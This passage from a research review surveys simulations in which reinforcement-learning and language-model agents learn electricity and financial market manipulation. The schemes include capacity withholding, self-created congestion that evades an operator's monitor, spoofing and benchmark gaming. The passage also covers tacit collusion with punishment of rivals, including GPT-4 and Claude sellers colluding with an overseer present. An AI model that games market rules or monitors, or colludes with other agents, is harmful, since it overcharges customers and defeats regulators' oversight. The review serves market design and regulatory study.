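| First-market profit only | −5 | 662 |
| Total profit | −92 | 1,335 |

The agent gave up €87 more a week in the first market, and the aggregator gained €673 in the later ones. When the first agent had no stake in the later profit, it hardly withheld at all, although it had the same choice. This comparison resembles taking away a trader's transmission right to see whether the trader stops making losing purchases.

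The €673 came partly from relieving congestion and partly from balancing payments, which the aggregator collected for producing more than it had scheduled. The aggregator sold 68 percent more flexibility in the one week that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail.

The strategy's payoff depended heavily on the aggregator's location on the grid. When Zhang and colleagues moved the aggregator to another point, its advantage from using the strategy fell from about €10,000 to €3,000. An agent might therefore find a very profitable scheme at one point on a grid even if it would find nothing elsewhere.

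Zhang and colleagues also let all ten aggregators use the strategy. Their total profit in the test weeks rose to €7,108, from €6,120 with one strategic aggregator and €5,055 with none. So the strategy remained profitable when everyone used it, although universal use can make it unprofitable on a grid where the plants in the surplus area could cover all demand.

The description by van der Holst and colleagues is accurate but a little generous. The agents had no information about the grid or their rivals' costs, and after training each agent used only its own information. But during training, each agent's critic received all the aggregators' observations and bids, which is more than real competitors would share.

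The other paper, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Energy Trading* by Ye, Papadaskalopoulos and colleagues (2022), also covers the sale of flexibility. Zhang and colleagues describe its agents as cooperative devices in one community that aim for profit in both markets. Cooperative agents could still exploit a grid operator, but they are weaker evidence of how competing companies' programs would behave.

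### Aggregators that inflate their own baseline

A more recent experiment in *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of shared information. It simulated a Swiss local grid with 24 or 34 aggregators, each running one battery. Every hour, each aggregator submitted a price, a quantity of flexibility and its planned charging. Each was rewarded only for its own profit, and no critic saw every aggregator's data.

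The operator bought flexibility whenever the expected flow on one critical line exceeded 98 percent of its rating. The expected flow included the aggregators' planned charging, so they could create the need for their own service. At the minimum price of about 150 Swiss francs per megawatt-hour, an aggregator that relieved 0.1 megawatt-hours of an overload it had caused would earn about 15 francs.

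The agents learned to bid in ways that increased the operator's purchases of flexibility under all four learning methods. The operator bought flexibility in about 5 percent of hours when bids were honest. With one type of learning agent, that share rose to 18.7 percent with 24 aggregators and 15.4 percent with 34.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the honest batteries stayed idle, and any charging, even for innocent reasons, would have added load to the line. But Pan and colleagues also ran a version in which a monitor removed the agents' planned charging from the calculation. With 34 aggregators, this cut daily purchases from about 3.2 megawatt-hours to 0.15. Each agent's daily return fell from about 118 francs to 1, so almost all of the profit had come from congestion that the agents had planned themselves.

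The scheme may have been easier to learn because all the aggregators in the runs with these figures shared one neural network, so whatever the network learned from one of them changed the behavior of all. Small batteries have little effect on a line individually but a large one when many charge together. Two of the four methods used separate networks, though, and the purchases increased with those as well.

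This is the best evidence so far that competing agents can find a form of increase-decrease gaming on their own. The designers made planned charging one of the three choices, but a battery company would have to report its plans in any such market. The monitor's success is less reassuring than it looks, because a simulator can identify exactly which charging the agents added, while a real operator has to guess what a battery would have done otherwise. Van der Holst and colleagues point out that monitoring works less well when companies submit plans that look reasonable for their equipment.

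### Withholding and company size

Researchers have long observed simulated power companies learning to withhold capacity. In *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets*, Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007) simulated sellers on a two-point grid, and the sellers learned to withhold capacity through a version of Q-learning.

The later paper *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) modeled a far larger market, the United Kingdom in 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. It varied the share of capacity that the learning bidder controlled. Average prices rose by about 25 percent once that share exceeded about 11 percent, and increased exponentially above about 35 percent.

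A large company can profit from withholding more easily than a small one. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 megawatts lost $2,000 an hour by idling 200 of them, and profited if the price rose by more than $2.50. A company with only 300 megawatts and the same costs would also lose $2,000 an hour by idling 200, but the price would have to rise by more than $20 because the company would have only 100 megawatts left to sell.

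Kell and colleagues also found that a price cap of about twice the average market price greatly reduced the effect. The thresholds of 11 and 35 percent are specific to their model, and the researchers expect different values in other countries. They also modeled groups of companies that colluded from the start, so their results show the effect of size but not whether separate companies would learn to cooperate.

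Pan and colleagues let all the generators learn at once. On a model of the British grid with 66 generators, the agents learned to bid around 1.5 times their costs in the day-ahead market. They stopped there because no generator would have gained by bidding higher on its own. On two other grids, the bids settled at 1.07 to 1.29 times costs.

In the real-time market, the same methods produced lower bids. A generator that raised its price there usually lost sales to a competitor, so training for profit pushed the bids back toward cost, in one case to 1.04 times cost.

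### An opportunity that the agents missed

According to the theory in the previous section, agents with market power should learn to withhold in almost any experiment. The battery aggregators in Pan and colleagues' study are an exception. They inflated the demand for flexibility but nearly always asked for about the minimum price, although at least one could have earned far more by asking for a very high price.

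This aggregator sold 8.86 megawatt-hours over 36 test days at the minimum price, for about 1,300 francs. When it raised its price by 0.25 percent, the operator bought from cheaper batteries first, and the aggregator's sales fell to 2.53 megawatt-hours, worth about 380 francs. The operator still needed that amount because the other batteries couldn't provide enough on some afternoons. On those afternoons the aggregator was a pivotal supplier and could have sold the same 2.53 megawatt-hours at 9,900 francs each, for about 25,000 francs.

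The agents missed this because they improved their bids in small steps. From the minimum price, each small step up lost money, and in two setups profit recovered only when the bid reached about 3.2 times the minimum. The software also made the search harder by converting the network's output into prices in a way that made changes near the minimum very small. A different conversion, or more random bids early in training, might have produced the opposite result.

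An agent's failure to find a scheme is weak evidence that the scheme is hard to find, because the failure may result from a technical choice that nobody considered important. A person who knew that the operator had no alternative would probably have quickly thought of asking for a lot more money.

The same problem affects tests of whether agents have finished learning. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a sensible test, which freezes the bidding strategies of all the generators except one, retrains that one, and measures how much more it earns. The largest gain was 1.27 percent, so the generators seemed close to an equilibrium. But the retrained generator is also a learning agent, so it could miss a distant high price just as the batteries did.

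### How the experiments compare

All the experiments in this table rewarded agents for profit. They differ in how much the designers gave the agents and in how strong the evidence is linking the agents' behavior to the manipulation scheme.

| Experiment | Scheme | What the designers supplied | Best check on the cause | Rediscovery? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zobernig and colleagues, two markets | Increase-decrease gaming | Restricted bids and one repeated day | Match with a calculated equilibrium | Yes, in a very simple market |
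| Zobernig and colleagues, four markets | Increase-decrease gaming | A training stage with only the two relevant markets | Comparison with unstaged training | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Withholding to create demand for flexibility | Withholding as the only strategic choice in the first market | Removing later profit from the reward | Partly |
| Pan and colleagues, batteries | Planned charging that causes congestion | Planned charging as one of three choices | Removing the added charging from the baseline | Yes |
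| Pan and colleagues, day-ahead market | Economic withholding | Bids at or above cost | Changing one generator's bid at a time | Yes, but of an easy scheme |
| Kell and colleagues | Economic withholding | Control of a chosen share of capacity | Varying that share | Yes, but of an easy scheme |

The two partial cases are still useful to market designers because they show that a loophole exists and is profitable, which regulators often want to know before approving new rules. They are less useful for predicting whether a company's trading program would find the loophole without help.

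### Benchmarks and spoofing in financial markets

None of these experiments involves an agent that trades at a loss to raise the value of a separate contract, as Constellation and Barclays did. The closest parallel comes from simulated financial markets.

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market with many ordinary traders and one potential manipulator. The manipulator also held a position outside the market, whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from the market's transactions. It used deep reinforcement learning to find trades that earned less in the market but raised the benchmark, and it gained more on its outside position than it gave up in the market.

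This is essentially what Barclays did with its power index, and it has the same structure as the virtual-bid scheme. The designers gave the agent the outside position and included it in the reward, which theory suggests is necessary.

The result doesn't carry over directly to electricity. A financial market produces a stream of transactions, so an agent gets many chances to see how its trades move the benchmark. A day-ahead power auction produces only one set of results a day, and the effect of a purchase depends on which transmission lines are full.

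Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, studied spoofing, which is placing orders to mislead other traders and then canceling them. He replaced a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated stock market with a learning agent that sought only to maximize profit, and the agent discovered spoofing on its own. He then added a program that recognized spoofing and used it to adjust the agent's rewards and actions. With this change, the agent avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

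Spoofing works only if other traders can see the false orders. Companies in a day-ahead power auction can't see one another's bids before it closes, so spoofing is more likely in Europe's intraday power markets, where companies trade continuously and can see the orders waiting to be filled.

### Schemes without a test

For most of the schemes in the enforcement cases, there appears to be no published experiment with learning agents. The most obvious gap is the scheme that combines virtual bids with transmission rights. *How to Use Reinforcement Learning to Facilitate Future Electricity Market Design?* (2023) already lets its agents place virtual bids in a day-ahead market, which is followed by a real-time market. Adding a transmission right's payout to the agents' reward, then removing it, would test the scheme directly.

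Simulations also don't seem to have tested JP Morgan's make-whole schemes, Enron's circular schedules, the paired trades for PJM's rebate, TransAlta's timed repairs or the sale of reserves that don't exist. The batteries in Pan and colleagues' study do something close to baseline inflation, but they only had to announce a plan. Rumford's mill had to run its own generators less for several days before it could collect anything, so a learning agent would have to wait much longer for its reward.

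Many existing simulators could not produce these schemes even with perfect agents. In Pan and colleagues' simulator, generators can only bid at or above cost, whereas JP Morgan needed to bid minus $30. The simulator's real-time market also takes the day-ahead schedule as given, so no agent can sacrifice profit in one market to gain in the other. These simplifications are sensible for studying ordinary bidding, but they remove the connections between markets that traders have exploited.

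## Simulations of agents colluding

In theory, tacit collusion is the hardest scheme for learning agents to find, but researchers have reported it in simulations for years. They mostly agree that the agents' prices are too high, but disagree about whether the agents have learned to punish undercutting or have failed to learn how to compete.

The reason the agents' prices stay high affects what would happen in a real market. If the agents have only failed to compete, a better program could enter, undercut them and take their sales. If they punish undercutting, the newcomer would earn more by keeping its own price high.

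### Two programs that punished price cuts

The best-known experiment concerns ordinary products, not electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price. Each program observed both prices from the previous round, so it had 225 states and 3,375 values to estimate. The discount factor γ was 0.95. The programs chose at random at first and explored less over time.

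A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit a company ended up with, πᴺ is its profit at the competitive price, and πᴹ is its profit if the two companies act together as a monopoly. If a company would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, and it actually earns $185, the profit gain is 85 percent, which was the average in the version Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. The gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent across the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed they tried.

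Calvano and colleagues define collusion as a system of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up, so they did not accept high prices alone as proof of it. To look for punishments, they waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round.

The products cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.9. In one common outcome, both programs charged 1.78. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own to about 1.54 in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The program that made the cut lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. Across all sessions, more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable.

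The other program dropped its price to about 1.54 even when the forced cut went only to 1.66. If it had just been copying the cut, or drifting back to its usual price after a disturbance, it would not have gone below 1.66.

Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment was impossible or pointless. Programs without memory earned little more than competitive profits. When γ was only 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the wide spacing between available prices could account for most of that. Calvano and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak had given the opposite result. Its programs held back even more output when they had no memory and ignored the future, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

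The programs also colluded under less favorable conditions, though less successfully.

| Change to the experiment | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85 percent |
| Three companies | 64 percent |
| Four companies | 56 percent |
| One company's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71 percent |
| Small random changes in demand | 80 percent |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70 percent |
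| One company enters and leaves at random | Below 60 percent |

The figures for three and four companies partly reflect poorer learning. With four companies, each program had more than 750,000 values to estimate but explored no longer than before. When Calvano and colleagues let three programs explore more, the profit gain rose to about 75 percent. Random entry and exit weakened the collusion itself most, as punishments became mild and undercutting was often profitable.

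The experiment's main weakness as a prediction is its training time. With medium settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take 97 years in a market that clears once an hour, although the programs began to raise their prices much sooner.

Companies could avoid most of this delay by training their programs in a simulator, but a program trained with one partner does not immediately collude with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered to somewhat below 85 percent in less than a tenth of the original training time.

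### Four generators on a seven-point grid

Collusion is harder to recognize in electricity auctions. Companies usually have to infer from prices and their own sales that a rival has undercut them, and a full power line can raise prices even if rivals aren't colluding.

Few researchers had looked for collusion among learning agents in these conditions. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) builds on two earlier studies. Liang and co-authors (2020) examined how the agents' discount factors affected market outcomes. Aliabadi and Chan (2022) called an outcome collusive if every company earned more than it would in any Nash equilibrium of the market. Their method requires calculating all the equilibria, which is practical only for a very simple market. It also measures how much the agents earn, but not whether they would punish a rival.

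Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted Aliabadi and Chan's grid, which has seven points and four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts. They varied three things:

- Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 megawatts.
- The generators' costs were all €20 per megawatt-hour, or ranged from €10 to €30, or from €1 to €40.
- The power lines had either their normal limits or unlimited capacity.

This gave 18 market settings. In the settings without line limits, any three generators could have met even the highest demand, so no single generator was a pivotal supplier.

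Each generator's agent used TD3, the algorithm from the six-point grid experiment, with γ set to 0.99. It chose a single number, the slope of its offer. For example, a plant with costs of €20 per megawatt-hour and a slope of 240 would offer the first twelfth of its capacity at €30 and the last at €250. An agent could not bid below cost or price each twelfth separately. After each round, it saw its own output and profit and the prices at all seven points, but not its rivals' bids.

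The agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each setting, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measured the last 10,000, after random exploration had faded. Prices were only modestly above the competitive level when the lines had unlimited capacity. Prices were much higher with normal line limits, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. Market power is also greatest in these conditions, so we can't tell from the prices whether the agents were colluding.

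### Three tests for collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then picked the settings that looked most suspicious. They required that the agents' behavior was stable enough to test, that the agents were not all bidding at the upper limit, and that at least one generator could have immediately earned more by changing its bid. Three settings qualified, all with normal line limits, and went through three tests.

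The punishment test resembles the forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. One generator stops following its learned strategy and instead makes whichever bid would earn it the most in each round if the others repeated their last bids. If the agents are colluding, the others should lower their bids enough to hurt the deviating generator, then gradually raise them again.

In the short-sight test, the agents learn again with a very low γ and very little memory. Collusion requires both foresight and memory, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected lower bids.

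In the price-war test, the generators start from their learned bids and take turns switching to whichever bid would earn them the most immediate profit. If they are colluding, the first to switch should gain, but profits should fall below their starting level as the others respond.

| Setting | Punishment test | Short-sight test | Price-war test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low demand, costs of €1 to €40 | Rivals cut their bids, then raised them again | Punishments disappeared | Early gains, then generally lower profits |
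| Low demand, costs of €10 to €30 | Two of three rivals reacted strongly | Punishments disappeared | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
| Medium demand, costs of €1 to €40 | No clear punishment | No punishments to remove | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion, but that ordinary market power better explains the high prices in the third. Those prices would have looked just as suspicious on their own, so high prices alone are not enough to establish collusion.

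The two positive results are less solid than a perfect score on three tests suggests. In the short-sight test, some agents bid lower than before, but others bid higher. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still counted the test as evidence of collusion, because the agents no longer punished a rival that deviated. But an agent with almost no memory can hardly react to what a rival did earlier, so the punishments were almost certain to disappear.

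This differs from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where profits collapsed when the programs lost their memory or foresight. On the seven-point grid, the agents could punish but didn't seem to need to, since they bid about as high without punishments. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute much of the high bidding to the line limits alone. If they are right, preventing the punishments would save customers little.

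The price-war test can also mistake a failure to learn for collusion. A colluding agent passes up an immediate profit to avoid a price war, but an agent may also pass it up because it never discovered the profitable bid. The battery agents in the previous section missed a far larger opportunity because small steps toward it lost money.

The punishment test is therefore the best evidence for collusion. But in that test, one generator barely reacted in the setting with costs of €10 to €30. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest this was because the other two rivals could punish the deviating generator without its help. They also report no averages over repeated training runs, whereas Calvano and colleagues averaged 1,000 sessions and found that the programs' strategies varied a lot between sessions.

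### Fixed demand and shared training

Demand, costs and line limits never changed during a run. Once exploration had ended, only a rival's bid could move the price, so a fall in price was an unusually clear sign that someone had undercut the other agents. In a real auction, the price might also fall because of wind, mild weather or a plant returning from repairs.

We also can't treat two out of 18 as the rate at which agents collude, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied the tests only to the three cases where they thought collusion most likely. They also chose a grid on which collusion was known to be possible and profitable. Both choices were sensible for finding out whether collusion can happen at all.

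As in the earlier simulation with ten aggregators, the training also gave each agent's critics access to the other agents' bids, which competitors would not have.

An experiment on a simpler market suggests that taking rivals' bids into account during training helps agents reach an equilibrium. *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) compared two training methods in a day-ahead auction. The methods differed only in whether an agent's critic took rivals' bids into account. Agents whose critics did so reached an equilibrium. The others settled on bids that they could have improved, because they could not distinguish a rival's new bid from a change in the market itself.

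Agents that real companies trained separately would be in the second position. They might never learn the punishments that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou observed, but prices wouldn't necessarily be lower, since agents that fail to reach an equilibrium can also get stuck at high prices.

### Collusion by mistake

The economists Abada and Lambin came to suspect that this had happened in their own experiment. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of their work, describes a few companies that each operate many household batteries. Batteries earn money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, which narrows the price difference. The companies therefore earn more if they all trade less. Their Q-learning programs received only past prices and their own payoffs, and soon earned much more than they would have under competition. Abada and Lambin described this as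 collusion.

*Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of the study (2023), called the outcomes only "seemingly collusive" and argued that poor exploration could be the cause.

In a simple example, two identical plants are run by agents that have no memory and choose between a high and a low offer. If both offer high, each earns $6,000 an hour. If both offer low, each earns $2,000. If only one offers low, it earns $8,000 and the other earns nothing. A low offer earns an agent more whatever the other does, so two agents that had learned properly would both offer low.

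Now suppose that a price war leaves both agents estimating that the low offer earns $2,000, and they then happen to switch to the high offer at the same time. They earn $6,000 each, and their estimates for the high offer rise to $6,000. An agent that switched back to the low offer alone would earn $8,000, but neither agent's estimate reflects this, because the last time they bid low, the rival did too. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent would have to try the low offer 11 times against a high-bidding rival before its estimate passed $6,000. If exploration ends before then, both agents will bid high forever, although neither can punish the other.

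In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) analyzed a simplified model of this situation. They found that agents do not learn to cooperate if they explore at a constant rate for an unlimited time. If exploration fades too quickly, the agents can remain stuck at the high price. In simulations, agents that could remember the previous round also cooperated less when they explored more.

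Abada and colleagues then replaced Q-learning with three other methods (Exp3, Reinforce and an actor-critic method similar in structure to TD3), and the apparent collusion disappeared. The Exp3 result is weak evidence because Exp3 has no memory and could not have punished a competitor. They also note that den Boer and co-authors had already shown in 2022 that Exp3 did not lead to cooperation. But Reinforce did have memory and still did not collude.

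The actor-critic program also consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed directly. A company whose rivals used simple programs that set high prices would therefore have a reason to buy a better one, which could end the high prices. Abada and colleagues add that if companies keep using overly simple programs anyway, that might itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

### How well the sceptics' explanation fits

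Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that learning programs sometimes arrive at high prices even where collusion is impossible. They call this spurious collusion and attribute it partly to how much and how the programs explore. Their original experiment is harder to dismiss as spurious. Poor exploration can explain why two programs keep charging 1.78, but not why one of them drops to 1.54 when the other cuts its price, or why both then return to 1.78. In about half the sessions of the version they studied most closely, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy.

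The sceptics' explanation fits the seven-point grid better. The price-war test showed that generators in the two low-demand settings could have immediately earned more by changing their bids. The short-sighted agents often bid at similar levels, so they probably passed up immediate profits too, with almost no reason to do so because they gave future profits almost no weight. Incomplete learning explains that behavior well, unlike collusion or market power. The agents with normal memory did punish rivals, so collusion and incomplete learning may both be partly right about the same market.

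There is also evidence that better algorithms can still collude. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues simulated three or five sellers using two common neural-network methods. Prices ended above the competitive level in every version. On average, they even exceeded the monopoly price, because the sellers raised and lowered their prices together in a cycle.

However, the outcome was much the same when the sellers could not see one another's prices. Without that information, sellers have no obvious way to identify and punish a rival, so the high prices may have been spurious in Calvano and colleagues' sense. A cartel would also have no reason to charge more than the monopoly price, which earns it the most.

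The choice of algorithm clearly matters, but agents using simple methods do not always collude, and those using advanced methods sometimes do. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents, which used an advanced method, learned to punish in two of the three settings tested.

### Speculators that trade too little

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, simulates a financial market in which several speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly moves to the correct value and little profit remains, so a cartel would trade less. In the simulations, the speculators were Q-learning agents that did not communicate, and they made more money than competing speculators would have.

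*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulated agents that colluded for different reasons depending on how much random trading there was in the market. With little random trading, the agents learned to hold back and to treat a large price movement as a sign that someone had traded too heavily. They then traded aggressively for a while as punishment. With a lot of random trading, price movements were useless as a sign of heavy trading, but the agents still traded too little because heavy trading had sometimes led to large losses by bad luck and they had stopped trying it. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels, neither mechanism worked well and the agents competed.

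Power prices also vary randomly a lot, so this result is relevant to electricity even though the markets differ. It suggests that as a market gets noisier, collusion could first become harder, and then high prices could emerge for another reason. A regulator could not assume that unpredictable wind and demand would keep learning agents competitive.

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three researchers then studied agents that could plan. Besides reacting to past rewards, as ordinary Q-learning does, these agents predict how the market will develop. The market also included traders who buy because the price has been rising. The planning agents learned to push the price above the asset's true value when good news arrived, then sell to these traders as the price came back down.

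The plan is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the price is far above the true value, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan. And if somebody prevents the bubble from forming, the others can do little to punish them. The agents overcame both problems without communicating, at least when there were many trend-following traders.

These agents distorted a price over several steps to profit later, so their behavior is closer to the schemes in the enforcement cases than anything else in the research on collusion. Planning could also make multi-step schemes easier to find in electricity markets. In the earlier example of JP Morgan's evening and midnight bids, a Q-learning agent needed several lucky nights to learn that the sequence was profitable, whereas an agent with a good model of the market could calculate the profit beforehand.

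But the bubble has no close equivalent in an hourly power auction. A trader can't buy power for one hour and sell it in the next without a battery, and a high price in one hour doesn't by itself attract buyers in the next. Contracts for power delivered months later would be a better place to look for a bubble.

### From simulations to real auctions

Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents carry over to real markets better than experiments with people do, because the agents can't tell a simulation from reality. The agents may behave the same way in both, but this argument doesn't account for differences between the markets they learn in, and the simulated ones are much simpler than a real power auction.

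Changing demand is the most obvious difference. Random changes in demand reduced the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' experiment by only 5 to 15 percentage points, but demand had just three levels. In a power auction, demand, wind, fuel prices and plant outages all change at once, and a rival may bid lower because its fuel has become cheaper. Calvano and colleagues had not tested lasting changes in one company's costs, which they acknowledge could make it hard for a program to identify when to punish. Public information about rivals' offers, like Alberta's old trading report, would remove much of this difficulty.

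A large number of bidders is a weaker safeguard against collusion than it appears. A national market may have dozens of companies, too many for tacit collusion to last easily, but when a power line is full, only a few of them can supply the area behind it. Four generators is a realistic number for such an area. But lines fill up and clear again as demand changes, so the group of competitors changes too. This resembles the random entry and exit that weakened collusion the most in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Agents would have the best chance of colluding where the same line is full at predictable times and the same few companies are behind it.

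Learning in a live market would also be slow, and the random bids would be expensive. The 100,000 rounds on the seven-point grid would take more than 11 years in hourly auctions, or just under a year in a real-time market that clears every five minutes. Training in a simulator would avoid both problems, but the company would have to guess how its rivals' programs behave. Calvano and colleagues' re-matched programs adapted to new partners in far less time, but both sides used the same kind of algorithm and had already learned to collude.

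Nearly all these experiments gave every company the same kind of program, but real competitors may use different methods, update them at different times or bid against people. Nobody has shown that separately trained agents would learn to punish each other in a power auction with realistic changes in demand. Until someone does, high bids from learning agents in a congested area are more likely to come from market power, which each agent can discover alone, than from collusion.

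## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents may avoid the long search that holds back reinforcement-learning agents. In an earlier example, a reinforcement-learning agent needed about 220 hours of trading to tell whether its gains on a transmission right outweighed its losses on purchases. Before placing a bid, a language model could read the rule that links the right's payout to the day-ahead price, estimate from past prices how far a purchase moves that price, and calculate the best amount to buy.

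A language-model agent might not need to calculate the scheme, because it could recall it from FERC's published orders. But the same orders report large penalties, and a model that has learned about them might refuse to use the scheme.

Most of the evidence about how these agents behave comes from simulated shops and commodity auctions, so it bears on power markets only indirectly.

### Pricing agents that avoided price wars

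In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the simulated market where Calvano and colleagues had found collusion between Q-learning programs. Two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 each set prices for one company, with plain-language instructions to maximize long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of data on both companies' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received its own notes from the previous period, since it otherwise kept no memory. The agents could not exchange messages, and the instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was a program.

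The researchers tried two versions of the instructions. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the second, they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47 in 21 runs each. With the first, profits were close to monopoly levels. With the second, the average price was 1.69, compared with a monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain was about 55 percent.

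In an hourly market, 300 periods would take less than two weeks, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs would have needed decades to settle.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the version about profitability with the much more capable GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43 percent, so GPT-5.2 still overcharged, though less profitably than GPT-4.

To find out why, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced the agent's plans with one of two sentences. The one about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and the one about undercutting lowered it by about as much. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that alone can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

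In practice, the agents retaliated weakly. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profitability instructions charged only about 1 cent less in the next period. The Q-learning programs had responded to a price cut by undercutting the rival. When the two versions of GPT-4 competed directly, the one with the instructions about selling more earned more.

These agents' restraint probably came more from expecting a price war than from having experienced one. Reinforcement-learning agents have to discover by experience that rivals punish undercutting, whereas a language model may have already learned this from its training text. But a company with a less cautious agent could exploit this restraint.

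Fish and colleagues also ran an auction in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Competition should have pushed the bids up to the item's full value. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average profit of 11.5 percent of that value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents told that higher bids win more often. Two agents that always bid almost nothing would each have earned about 50 percent, so even the more successful agents were far from a perfect cartel.

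### Rivals with different programs

Real competitors would probably use different models and instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences affect collusion. They ran their sellers on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, and made each agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximize profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
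| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22 percent |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0 |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10 percent |
| One agent with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7 percent |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8 percent |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2 percent |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21 percent |
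| Three patient agents | 36 percent |
| Four patient agents | 11 percent |
| Five patient agents | 3 percent |

The effect of patience conflicts with an earlier result. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and the average price hardly changed. The wording may explain the difference, since a general preference for early profit is much vaguer than a fixed horizon. The instruction even seems to have backfired, because the agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars.

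The rows with three and four sellers are the most worrying for electricity, because few companies can supply an area when the power line into it is full. The row on unequal data is more reassuring, because it suggests that publishing less about past offers, as Alberta did, might also weaken collusion between language models.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market closer to electricity, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Many standard learning programs eventually bring prices close to cost in such a market. But language models that set a new price every period and could read both sellers' full price history kept prices high.

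Other agents received only a summary of their own profits. Every 25 periods, they chose how often to charge each possible price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved toward cost. An agent's behavior therefore depended on the model, its instructions and the software around it. A power company that gave its agent less information to save money might accidentally make the agent more competitive.

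Bichler and colleagues are less confident than Keppo and colleagues that variety protects customers. In one of their mixed markets, an agent that could see the full record set a high price, and an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned to charge somewhat less. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win back sales, then raised it again. Both earned more than they would have by pricing at cost, although their prices never stabilized. The two studies are compatible because Keppo and colleagues' most disruptive combination paired a language model with Q-learning, whereas both agents in this market were language models.

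These agents chose prices, but withholding often means choosing how much to sell. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell and divided the products among themselves. Generators might similarly leave certain hours or places to each other, although the experiment did not include power lines or a second market.

### Messages, supervision and pressure

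In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They did not name the metals, so that the models could not use memorized real prices.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
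| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers cannot exchange messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can exchange messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led the sellers to coordinate more and ask for higher prices, but the sellers earned less overall, presumably because buyers refused many of their offers. Profits varied so much between sessions that the difference in earnings could be due to chance. The average price was higher when all the sellers used GPT-4.1 ($91.44) than when they all used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($88.63).

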